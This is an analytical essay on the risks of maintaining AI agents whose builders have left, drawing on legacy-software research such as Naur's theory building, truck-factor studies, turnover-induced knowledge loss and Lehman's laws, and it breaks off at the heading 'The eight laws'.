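# Maintaining AI agents after their builders have left: what the evidence from legacy software predicts

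## What is inherited when an AI agent's builders leave

A prompt-based agent is a software system in which a language model, working from written instructions, chooses actions and calls tools. A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text that produces text in reply to text. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a database, makes a payment or sends an email. Companies use these agents to help with customer care, prepare requests for insurance approval and sort through faults in their computer systems. The person who wrote the instructions often changes jobs while the agent is still running, and whoever takes over has to maintain an agent they did not help build.

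Ordinary software has had this problem for decades, and researchers have measured much of it, including what maintenance costs, what knowledge departing developers take with them, and how programs change as they age. Direct evidence about agents is thin. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from sustained operation. Evidence from older software is probably the best basis for a forecast, provided one checks where agents differ.

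In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order, and either refunds the money, refuses, or passes the case to a human. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any customer writes, is 900 words long. Most of it is unsurprising, but one line forbids refunds on orders placed on a Friday, and nothing in the prompt explains why. The employee who wrote it left 14 months ago. The agent runs on one model version (a fixed release of a trained model), which the provider will withdraw in 90 days.

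### What the new maintainer receives

A new maintainer inherits more than the prompt, which is the part people think of first. Ge and colleagues treat the agent as a whole software system whose behaviour comes from its programs, configuration, tool interfaces and model together. The maintainer needs to know whether they can read each part, change it, and freeze it by keeping a copy that will go on working the same way.

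| Part | Read it? | Change it? | Freeze it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, it is plain language | Yes, in minutes | Yes, as a saved file |
| Examples of good answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Yes | The wording, yes; the service behind the tool may belong to another team | The wording only |
| Surrounding code | Yes, for a programmer | Yes | Mostly; outside libraries and services move |
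| Stored memory from past sessions | Usually, though there may be a lot of it | Yes, with unpredictable effects | As a snapshot; the live store keeps growing |
| Evaluation suite | If there is one | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | As far back as the company kept them | No | Yes, by copying them before they expire |
| Model | No | Only by choosing another or training it further | Rarely, if another company hosts it |

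The items at the top of the table are the easy ones to take over. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. People wrote 79% of the prompts by hand, more than half of those with some help from a language model. Just over half of the agents had prompts under 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A few ran past 10,000, typically in agents that face outside clients and need many guardrails. The refund agent's 900 words come to roughly 1,200 tokens, which take about five minutes to read. The counterpart for coding agents is an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which gives the agent standing instructions for one project.

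The model is the hardest part to inspect. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, which a maintainer can access only by sending text and reading the output. A team with an open model can store the weights, the numbers that training sets, for as long as it likes, but it cannot read a refund policy out of them. Half of the teams combined several models, and some kept old models running beside new ones because the new ones broke their workflows.

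An evaluation suite is a stored set of test cases with a rule for scoring the agent's answers or actions. Often the builders never made one. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked without a benchmark set, relying on user feedback, monitoring, and trials of one version against another. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark project drawn from agents in commercial use, reports a survey of 27 AI product companies in which 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of those who answered relied on human judgement to check the agent's work. If that judgement belongs to one expert, the team loses its test when the expert leaves.

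Logs are more useful to a maintainer than they appear. Ge and colleagues retell the case of Claude Research, a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent hands out searches to other agents. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether bad queries, bad choice of sources or failing tools caused this until it added tracing, a record of the steps the agents took in live use. A maintainer who inherits an agent without such records can start keeping them, but cannot recover the steps the agent took before then.

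Agents also hold access rights. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 12% were unsure how they represented the agent's identity. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026), drawing on a report from the vendor Nudge Security, describes the same practice with agents that employees build inside sales and project software. If the refund agent runs on its author's login, closing that account when the author leaves could stop the refunds, but leaving it open keeps the former employee's access active.

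Part of this handover is now a routine office procedure. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) defines ownerless agents as those whose creators have left the organisation. According to Microsoft's instructions, a new owner assigned by an administrator gets full rights to edit and delete the agent, plus any files the previous owner uploaded. The previous owner loses all access, including read access, so someone who has only moved to another department can no longer open the agent to explain it. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* announces that administrators can also reassign ownerless agents to managers in bulk, so the new owner may never have built an agent. The procedure has no step for recording the reasons behind an agent's design.

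### Intent, rationale, specification and behaviour

Intent is what the builders wanted the system to do, which in the shop's case was to refund honest customers quickly. Rationale is the reason for a particular instruction. The line "no refunds on orders placed on a Friday" presumably had one, perhaps that the shop ran final-sale promotions on Fridays. A specification is a written statement of what the system should do, and the Friday line is an example. Actual behaviour is what the system does. The agent might refuse refunds on nearly all Friday orders but still grant one to a customer who writes that the kettle caught fire.

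The missing rationale causes the most trouble here, because the text of the line doesn't show why it was added. If the line dates from promotions that ended last year, it is turning away customers needlessly and should be deleted. If it was added because Friday payments clear late and the shop once refunded money it had never received, deleting it would expose the shop to that loss again.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, from intent debt, the lack of up-to-date records of goals, constraints and rationale. A follow-up, *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), tests for cognitive debt by whether anyone on the team can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. The refund agent's new maintainer fails this test on the Friday line and has no document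 to consult.

Organisations in this position tend to use the system itself as documentation. *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension* describes how official documents go out of date until staff depend on the running software to learn how their own processes work, and the software becomes "the oracle for the organization". A conventional program can at least fill that role consistently, but an agent can take a different path on each run, so a maintainer who infers the refund policy from its behaviour may infer a different one from the next run.

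### Legacy systems and kinds of maintenance

Engineers call an inherited system like this a legacy system, but they disagree about what the term means. The dictionary sense is old technology. *Challenges in migrating legacy software systems to the cloud* (2020) traces the term in the computing literature to 1990, when it meant a previous or outdated computer system. The paper also quotes an early definition of legacy systems as large systems "that we don't know how to cope with" but that the organisation cannot do without. In the programmers' handbook *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, Michael Feathers notes the slang sense, code that is hard to change and that nobody understands, but defines legacy code as "simply code without tests".

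Anyone can check whether code meets Feathers's definition of legacy code, which is code without tests. Spinellis's review of Feathers's book acknowledges the definition's clarity of purpose but calls it idiosyncratic, and uses "legacy code" to mean valuable code that one generation of developers leaves to the next. *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*, a programmer's blog post, credits the book with starting a habit of rigorous testing but rejects its definition.

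Recent papers use several criteria for what makes a system legacy. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes a business-critical system that grows harder to maintain as its technology ages, its documentation decays and expertise declines. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) finds no definitive criterion, and notes that academics stress outdated technology while practitioners care about continuing business value. *On migration to Perpetual Enterprise System* (2021) departs furthest from the dictionary definition. It counts a system as legacy when the organisation cannot properly run and maintain it because it lacks expertise, documentation, external services or a few other things, and concludes that the problem is "largely a human resources and supply chain issue".

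The refund agent is not a legacy system by age, since it may be only two years old. Whether it is one by Feathers's test depends on whether its author left an evaluation suite, and the surveys above suggest the author probably didn't. The supply-chain definition fits it well, because the expertise was lost 14 months ago, the documentation never existed and the external service ends in 90 days. According to the paper that gives this definition, bespoke systems also become legacy very quickly, and 17 of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had built their own code around the model. From here on, a legacy system means a system of any age that is still in use and that its present maintainers did not build and do not fully understand.

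Maintenance is the work of changing a system after release. The usual division into types goes back to Swanson's *The Dimensions of Maintenance* (1976). Bernstein's *The Maintenance of Software Products* gives the version in an older edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 14764. Corrective maintenance repairs defects found in use, such as a refund agent that pays the same customer twice. Adaptive maintenance keeps the product usable when its surroundings change. For example, a shop may have to move its refund agent to another model version within 90 days, though nothing in the agent is broken. Perfective maintenance adds or improves something, such as the option of store credit. That edition also has a fourth category, preventive maintenance, in which developers fix faults before they cause failures. Adaptive maintenance is the awkward kind for an inherited agent because somebody outside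 the company sets the deadline.

### How common ownerless agents are

No published figure gives the number of agents in daily use whose builders have left. The available figures measure related things, and most come from security vendors.

The largest count is of idle agents. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks and noted when each had last run. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 60-day figure includes healthy ones and the 180-day figure is safer. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, explains the pattern by saying that "in most companies nobody owns it". That may well be right, but Arrakis measured when agents ran, not whether they had owners.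 The refund agent would count as active because it runs all day.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Eighty-two percent of respondents said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, overstates the first result, because the agents respondents reported had already been discovered. The Alliance also ran a separate survey for the company Strata and reported that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and 8% had no registry at all.

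Microsoft (2026) found from its own telemetry that 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents. It counted agents made with two Microsoft products and in use during the last 28 days of November 2025. Microsoft also reports that many organisations struggle to answer the question "Who owns them?", but gives no figure. All this is decent evidence that companies lose track of agents, but we can infer little from it about how many agents keep running after their builders leave.

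### The argument from legacy software

The case for expecting trouble has three premises.

1. Agents in use must keep changing.
2. The knowledge needed to change them safely is mostly unrecorded.
3. The missing knowledge is harder to recover from an agent than from code.

If all three hold, maintaining an inherited agent will cost at least as much as maintaining legacy code that does the same job.

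The first premise, that agents will need to keep changing, is the safest. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in the standard guide to software engineering knowledge, reports the view that large software in use is never complete and continues to evolve. Agents change for the same reasons as other software, such as new products and new refund laws, and also because the model provider changes its models on its own schedule.

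The second claim has broad but weak support. In *On The Gap Between Software Maintenance Theory and Practitioners' Approaches* (2021), practitioners named lack of documentation most often as a main difficulty in maintenance, at 22.3%, but this doesn't show that most of the knowledge is unrecorded. Storey argues that teams should record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible, and describes a student team that stalled in week eight of a course. Simple changes were breaking things, and although no one had left the team, no one could explain why it had made certain design decisions.

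A departure does more harm when few people hold the knowledge. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, thinks one or two people who can build and run AI tools is a realistic number for most small businesses. The truck factor is the smallest number of departures that would put a project in serious trouble, and in such a firm it is one or two.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute. If the Friday rule were a line of code, the maintainer still wouldn't know why it was there, but could see exactly when it applies and trace what depends on it. In a prompt, the line's effect depends on the model and on the roughly 890 other words, so it might do nothing, or make the agent less generous on Saturdays too. Asking a language model to explain the line is also risky. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*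 (2026) warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than giving no reason.

However, a prompt is short and in plain language, so people who cannot program can read it. Storey lists agent instructions among the documents that can preserve intent. A prompt that included the reason "because Friday orders are final sale" would record its intent better than most legacy code does. The premise therefore holds for behaviour that comes from the model's training and for instructions without reasons, but it may fail for a well-annotated prompt.

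The conclusion is also about how much work it takes to change an agent safely. A maintainer who deletes the Friday line and waits for complaints does almost no work that week.

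## What knowledge leaves with the builders, and what its loss costs

Changing the Friday line safely takes knowledge that its author never wrote down. Researchers disagree about how much of that knowledge could have been written down. They have had more success counting the files that nobody still on a project has worked on, and checking whether faults follow when people leave.

### Naur's argument

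In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation come second. He thought documents could never hold the most important part of that understanding. Naur called it a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

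1. People will want to change any program they use, because the world it deals with changes.
2. To make a change that fits, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. Nobody can reduce that judgement to rules, just as nobody can list the criteria by which they recognise a face or a tune.
4. Documents can pass on only what people can put into words.
5. Documents therefore cannot pass on what a programmer needs in order to change the program well.

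A regress argument in Naur's account of Ryle supports step 3. If acting intelligently meant following rules, following those rules intelligently would require further rules, and so on forever.

Naur also described two cases that he knew from personal experience or first-hand reports. In one, a group of programmers wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine, and received the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and the original group's advice. Several of the second group's main proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took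 over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, a member of the original group learned that the old structure was still visible, but that many additions had made it useless.

The other case was a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated program text, and could not think of any extra documentation that would help them. Programmers at the sites that ran the system had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but still regularly got stuck on problems that the original group solved easily.

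According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to fit in something new. Whoever wrote the Friday line would know which sales it was about and why the agent should refuse those customers instead of passing them to a human. If the shop introduced store credit, they could probably decide on the spot whether the rule should cover it. No document would settle that, because nobody had thought of store credit when the prompt was written.

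Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. It may keep running and producing useful results, so the death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He advises a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which should cost no more than reviving the old program and may cost less.

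This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Step 4 may be true, but a document doesn't have to contain the judgement if the reader brings it. Naur's own example of a theory is Newton's mechanics, which a person has only if they can recognise new situations where it applies. Many students learn to do this from a textbook and exercises, though usually with a teacher as well. A maintainer who has handled refunds at another shop might need only one sentence of documentation, stating that Friday orders are final sale. The compiler case is also ambiguous, since the second group overlooked things that were in the documents. Perhaps no document could have conveyed the design, or perhaps the group read the documents badly.

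Naur also concedes that a completely dead program is rare, because a new team usually includes someone with part of the old knowledge. He accepts that a dead program can be revived, but revival is costly, and the resulting theory may differ from the original and conflict with the program text in places. Whether rebuilding the theory is "impossible" therefore depends partly on whether a different theory counts. A maintainer doesn't need the original theory of the refund agent if a different one lets them make good changes.

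### What developers find hard to learn

Developers' complaints support Naur's account of what is lost. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) surveyed developers at Microsoft, and 66% said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (LaToza and Myers, 2010) asked 179 developers to list questions they had recently struggled with. The most common were about what the code was supposed to do and why someone had written it that way.

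*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) recorded 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and estimated that they spent about 58% of their time understanding code. Only some of that time is due to turnover, since developers have to reread their own and their colleagues' code even when nobody has left.

The most detailed evidence on departures comes from interviews. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard talked in 2021 to 27 developers and managers in a multinational's maintenance department and at two small firms. Some described having to guess what code was for. One manager asked, "What was he trying to do, here?" Others missed what Robillard calls tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into writing or speech. One developer said that a departing colleague could give an overview of a solution and some technical points, but not the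 knack of working with it.

Robillard collected 41 accounts of departures and classified them by three properties:

- **Complete or partial.** After a partial departure, colleagues can still ask the person questions. One retiree left contact details and offered to write down what the team should know.
- **Sudden or anticipated.** Two weeks' notice can feel sudden if the person has just built something new and nobody else is free to learn it.
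- **Permanent or temporary.** A holiday can cause the same trouble as a resignation if a customer reports a serious fault that weekend.

The classification is useful because employment status is a poor guide to whether a person's knowledge is still available. Several participants had contacted developers who had only moved to another team, but those developers remembered nothing about features they had built ten years earlier. In one of the small firms, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours a month, and the developers forgot important undocumented details even though they stayed on the project. Some people also felt awkward about contacting a colleague who had left, which made a partial departure complete in practice.

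The refund agent's author left 14 months ago and might still remember the reason for the Friday line. Calling them is the easiest thing to try, but it becomes less likely to work as time passes. Microsoft's procedure for ownerless agents makes remembering harder, because an author who can no longer open the agent has less to remind them.

Few participants reported that documentation had replaced the expert, and most described obstacles. One could not find the documents without the expert. Another said the company deleted the handover recordings when the employee left. A manager who had taken notes on how to run a program later had to work out what the notes meant. After one incomplete handover, a developer worked three or four days, perhaps more than eight hours a day, just to locate a fault.

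The interviews are good evidence of what can happen, but they don't show how often it does, because the sample is small and leans towards one kind of workplace. All the accounts of guessing at intent came from the multinational, where the participants maintained software for a living. When Robillard asked participants to check the findings, nine replied, and one from a small firm found it troubling that developers would ever have to guess at intent.

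### The truck factor

Researchers who want frequencies have to work from records of who changed which file. The simplest measure is the truck factor. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) calculates it in four steps for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

1. List everyone who has changed the project's files, and merge accounts that belong to the same person.
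2. For each file, give every developer an authorship score. It depends on whether they created the file and on how many changes they made compared with everyone else.
3. Treat the top scorer as the file's main author. A file may have more than one.
4. Find the smallest group of developers who are the main authors of at least half the files. The size of that group is the truck factor.

Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is the main author of four, Ben of three, Chloe of two and Dev of one. No one accounts for half the files alone, but Ana and Ben together account for seven, so the truck factor is two. The method counts every file equally, so the truck factor would still be two if Dev's one file handled payments.

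Of the popular open-source projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, 57% had a truck factor of one, 25% had two, and fewer than 6% had a truck factor above five. Most of these projects are therefore about as exposed to departures as the small firms with one or two AI builders that Mousicos described.

Of the projects studied, 315 (16%) had lost all their core developers at some point, and 59% of these losses came in the first two years of development. The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. This rule is imperfect, since about 18% of the core developers had at some time stopped contributing for more than a year and then returned.

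### Abandoned projects that came back

Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning at least one new developer joined the core group. Usually a single person was enough, and in 64% of cases that person arrived within a year.

In about 52 of the surviving projects (41%), all the new core developers were newcomers who first contributed after the old core had left. This seems to count against Naur's view that nobody can revive a dead program. If he were right, there should be hardly any such projects.

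A defender of Naur has two decent replies. The first is that most of the rescuers probably had more to go on than documents. Avelino and colleagues emailed them and got 33 answers. The most common motive, given by 17 people, was that they were already using the software, so they knew what it was for. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. The second reply is that Avelino and colleagues count a newcomer as a core developer for becoming the main author of enough files, so someone who threw out most of the old code and rewrote it would qualify. They would count that as a revival, although it is what Naur himself recommended.

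So the data show that a project can survive the loss of its original team, but they can't show whether documents alone would have been enough. Maintainers rarely have only documents, so Naur's "strictly impossible" matters less in practice than it seems to. The weaker claim that revival is difficult and often fails is well supported. Even among popular projects with public code, 59% did not recover. Many of these still received changes after the loss (a median of 126), but only from minor contributors.

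An inherited agent shares some features with the projects that survived. Those projects were younger than the others when they lost their core developers (a median of 1,095 days against 1,460) and somewhat smaller, though the difference in the number of files was negligible. But the agent doesn't have many outside users who can read its prompt and volunteer to maintain it, so the shop has to assign somebody, who may never have dealt with a refund.

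### Average quarters and bad quarters

The truck factor describes what would happen if the most important people left. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of actual departures on knowledge of the code at Avaya, a telecommunications company, and in Google's Chrome browser. It adapted a method banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in an unusually bad period.

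Version control systems record who last changed each line of a file. A line counts as abandoned if that person has left the project, and a file counts as abandoned once at least 90% of its lines are. Slides by Rigby and colleagues instead describe the rule as 90% of a file's owners having left, which would give a different answer for a file with one main author and nine people who each fixed a typo. Nassif and Robillard cleared up technical details with Rigby for their 2017 replication, *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, which uses the rule about lines.

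A quarter's loss, *L*, is the number of files that became abandoned during it. Knowledge at risk is the 95th percentile of *L*, a level that only 5% of quarters reach or exceed. Expected shortfall is the average of *L* in those worst 5% of quarters.

| Project | Source | Median | Mean | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall | Quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya | Rigby and colleagues | 130 | 209 | 642 | 797 | 8 |
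| Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) | Nassif and Robillard | 194 | 268 | 682 | 700 | 22 |
| Linux | Nassif and Robillard | 233 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 | 27 |
| Kodi (a media player) | Nassif and Robillard | 76 | 134 | 397 | 1,069 | 18 |
| GitLab | Nassif and Robillard | 9 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| Apereo CAS (a login service) | Nassif and Robillard | 0 | 9 | 41 | 103 | 15 |

At Avaya, 130 or fewer files became abandoned in half the quarters, but a few much worse quarters raised the mean to 209. In the worst 5% of quarters, the average was 797, nearly four times the overall mean. Suppose relearning a file takes half a day (an invented rate). An average quarter would then require about 105 working days, which two people could manage. One of the worst quarters would require about 400, enough to occupy more than six people full-time. A manager who staffs for the average would have enough people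 in most quarters but far too few in the worst ones.

The figures for Avaya's worst quarters are less reliable than they look. A one-in-20 quarter happens once every five years on average, but Rigby and colleagues had only two years of Avaya data. They fitted a curve to eight points and took the 642 and the 797 from its far end, so both numbers probably depend heavily on one very bad quarter.

Nassif and Robillard rebuilt the method from scratch and ran it on Chromium and seven other open-source projects. They found the same lopsided pattern, with many small losses and a few huge ones. Expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 times the mean at GitLab to 11.4 times at Apereo CAS, where at least half the quarters had no loss. The long tail remained when they divided the histories into two-week periods, which gave them many more data points.

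Rigby and colleagues simulated departures by picking the leavers at random, and the simulated losses were mostly larger than the real ones. Nassif and Robillard's replication found the same in every project except Linux, probably because people who have written a lot of a project are less inclined to leave it. Truck-factor estimates are based on the top contributors all leaving at once, so they tend to exaggerate the danger.

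All of this assumes that only the last person to change a line understands it. Nassif and Robillard call this a strong assumption and note that a reviewer may know a module in detail without changing it. The method also treats anyone who stops committing code as having left. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the original study, Wilson (2021) has similar reservations about counting file changes but knows of no better measure.

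It is also unclear how much harm an abandoned file does. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five projects more than half did. The counts don't show whether a file went untouched because it was working perfectly, in which case the lost knowledge has done no harm so far, or because everyone was afraid to touch it.

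Developers who take over abandoned files are usually experienced. Wilson reports that 81% of those who did so at Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54% at Chrome. Rigby and colleagues tried to predict the successor from records of who had changed which files, and were right 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. They estimated that having successors in place reduces the expected loss by as much as 15%. Companies that hand an ownerless agent to a manager who has never built one are doing the opposite of what these teams did.

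### Departures and defects

Audris Mockus, one of the researchers on the Avaya study, had earlier measured harm more directly than a count of abandoned files can, using the faults that customers reported. Aranda (2011) reviews the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Recent departures from the organisation were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported defects. Arrivals were not, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. Measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although the code's technical complexity mattered more.

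A replication on Chrome got the opposite result. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, used much the same model and found that departures and arrivals were both associated with fewer defects, after adjusting for how many people shared ownership of the code. They had not expected this. They point out that Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing when Mockus studied it, while Chrome was growing quickly. They also analysed whole directories, whereas Mockus analysed files.

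Departures may do harm when nobody who knows the code stays behind, which could explain both results. In a fast-growing team, someone who leaves usually has colleagues who have worked on the same directory. *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, a dissertation that includes the Chrome study, also found that the more widely a project spreads its knowledge, the less turnover is likely to affect it. But neither defect study tested this explanation, and because their results point in opposite directions, they don't establish that departures generally cause defects.

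Spreading the work around also has a drawback: in the Chrome data, code with more co-owners had more defects. Nassif and Robillard cite research by Bird and colleagues that similarly links strong individual ownership to higher quality. Having one careful author may well be the best way to write a prompt, for as long as that author stays.

Code review could avoid this dilemma. A reviewer reads a colleague's change before it goes live, and so learns about the file while the colleague remains its owner. Wilson suggests regular reviews and pair programming to spread knowledge through a team, and Robillard mentions a proposal to use reviews to reduce the number of files at risk from turnover. Researchers have tested that proposal by replaying the review histories of large projects with different reviewers assigned. This is encouraging, but a replay can only count who would have seen a file, not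 test whether somebody who approved the Friday line in March could explain it a year later.

### Who has worked on an agent's instructions

Edit histories provide some evidence of how concentrated this knowledge is for agents. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 448 instruction files from 283 public code repositories. The files were in four formats, each read by different coding tools. In every format, the median file had one author. The most active author's average share of the edits was 96.2% for AGENTS.md, 91.0% for CLAUDE.md, 90.8% for Cursor rules and 88.5% for GitHub Copilot instructions.

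These shares overstate how concentrated the editing is, because 40.4% of the files had only one recorded edit and therefore a share of 1.0. The effect is easy to remove for two of the formats. Among the Copilot files, 47.7% had a single edit, so for their overall average to be 0.885, the rest must average (0.885 − 0.477) / 0.523, or about 0.78. The same calculation for CLAUDE.md, where 34.4% had a single edit, gives about 0.86. Editing is still highly concentrated in these files, but their histories are short, and if two people each edit a file once, the top share is already 0.5.

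The source of the histories is a bigger problem. Shanto and colleagues took them from a dataset of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI coding agents had submitted, so the data leave out any changes a developer made to the instruction file by hand, outside such a pull request. Some of the missing edits must come from other people, so the true number of authors is probably higher. The recorded author may also sometimes be the coding agent's own account, and maintainers can't go back to the agent to ask why it added a line. The study doesn't count reviewers either, and they may be the only other people who know the reasons.

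With those allowances, one main author is still the best available guess for the typical instruction file. That is less alarming than it sounds, because most popular open-source projects also depend on one person. But the truck factor isn't informative here. It is the size of the smallest group behind half of a project's files, and a system prompt is usually a single file, so it will be one almost regardless of how the team works. A company can better judge how much it depends on a few people by counting how many could explain each instruction.

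The distinction between average and bad quarters carries over better. In an invented company with 40 agents, one enthusiast built 15 and 25 other employees built one each. One of these 26 people, chosen at random, leaves every quarter. The average loss is about 1.5 agents a quarter, but the company has a 1 in 26 chance (3.8%) of losing the builder of 15 agents and otherwise loses the builder of one. Knowledge at risk does not reflect the larger loss, because it measures only the loss at the 5% mark, which is still one agent. Expected shortfall is about 12. If heavy contributors really are less likely to leave, the bad quarter is rarer than this, but it still affects 15 agents.

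New maintainers will often have trouble finding out whom to ask. On average across the four formats, only 18.8% of the instruction files that Shanto and colleagues examined had a section on ownership or contacts. This was the rarest of the 16 kinds of content they looked for. Many projects also keep several instruction files whose contents differ. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file specifies Prettier for checking the formatting of JavaScript code, and another specifies a rival tool, Biome. The difference may be deliberate, or someone may have updated one file and forgotten the other.

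The same study offers some evidence of how much of this knowledge exists elsewhere. Shanto and colleagues had a language model write instruction files using material from each project's repository, then compared 278 passages with what the developers had written. Only 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent. Another 61.2% preserved part of it, typically losing specific requirements, and the rest missed it. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small by current standards. A stronger model would surely do better, but it still could not recover a requirement that the developers had recorded only in the instruction file.

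For some instructions, there may be no reasoning to recover. Pan and colleagues found that many prompt authors write with a language model's help. If a model suggested the Friday line and the author kept it because it looked sensible, the author never had the kind of reason Naur describes and could not supply one if asked.

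## Lehman's laws of software evolution and the evidence for them

Lost knowledge does little harm until somebody has to change the system. Naur assumed that people would want changes to any program they used. Meir Lehman, who worked at IBM and later at Imperial College London, looked for evidence in the release records of real software and eventually stated eight "laws of software evolution". His law of continuing change is nearly the same as the premise that agents in use must keep changing, so the evidence for it matters to anyone who inherits an agent.

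### The OS/360 releases

Lehman began with a confidential study of IBM's programming methods in 1969. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of four decades of research on the laws, reports that IBM gave the study little attention. Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady then analysed the release history of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system.

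In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) used 21 sets of release data. Each set included the release date, the system's size in modules (separately built parts of a program), and the number of modules the programmers had handled. They left out the first release because no users had yet reported faults in it. The individual figures varied erratically, but the averages were smooth. Plotted against the release number, size rose in roughly a straight line with a ripple around it.

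Most releases added fewer than about 400 modules. Three added more, and all three went badly. IBM had to follow one with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought delays and disappointing performance, and after release 20 the system split into at least two separate ones. Belady and Lehman explained the ripple in growth as feedback, in which pressure for new features speeds up growth until hurried design, thin testing and late documentation force a pause for repairs. But three bad releases are limited evidence, and Belady and Lehman chose the 400-module threshold after seeing which releases had gone wrong.

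Belady and Lehman also measured a system's complexity as the share of its modules that programmers handled for a release. If a system has 4,000 modules and a release involves 1,000 of them, the system's complexity is 0.25. They called this measure "clearly inadequate", because a release can involve many modules when the system is tangled or when the release is ambitious.

Lehman presented three laws in a lecture in 1974, with OS/360 as his only case. By 1978 he had looked at other systems and had five laws, and in 1980 he reworded three of them. He mentioned the need for a sixth in a footnote in 1991 and published the full set of eight in 1996.

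### Three types of program

At first Lehman applied the laws only to large programs, the kind that need several layers of management. Size was a poor criterion, because programs of similar size could age quite differently. In 1980 he instead classified programs by how they relate to the world. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises the three types with examples.

An S-type program has a specification that completely defines what it must do. One example is a program that finds the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers. For 4 and 6 the correct answer is 12, regardless of what changes in the world. A programmer may make the program faster or tidier, but any change that altered its answers would be a mistake.

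A P-type program addresses a problem that people can state exactly but solve only approximately. In chess, for example, the rules are fixed, and a computer could in principle choose its move by examining every possible continuation. There are far too many to examine, so programmers use shortcuts and improve them after seeing how the program plays.

An E-type program carries out a human activity and becomes part of it, as a shop's stock-control system does. Its builders can't fully specify the activity in advance, and the activity keeps changing, partly because of the program. The refund agent is clearly E-type.

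Lehman's laws don't apply to a correct S-type program, because it is finished. It is less clear whether they apply to P-type programs. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (Colyer, 2020), a commentary on Lehman's 1980 paper, applies the law of continuing change to both P-type and E-type programs, but by 1996 Lehman was claiming the laws only for E-type programs. The usual justification for excluding P-type programs is that chess, for example, stays the same while programmers' understanding of it improves, whereas a shop's products, customers and legal duties change.

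### The eight laws

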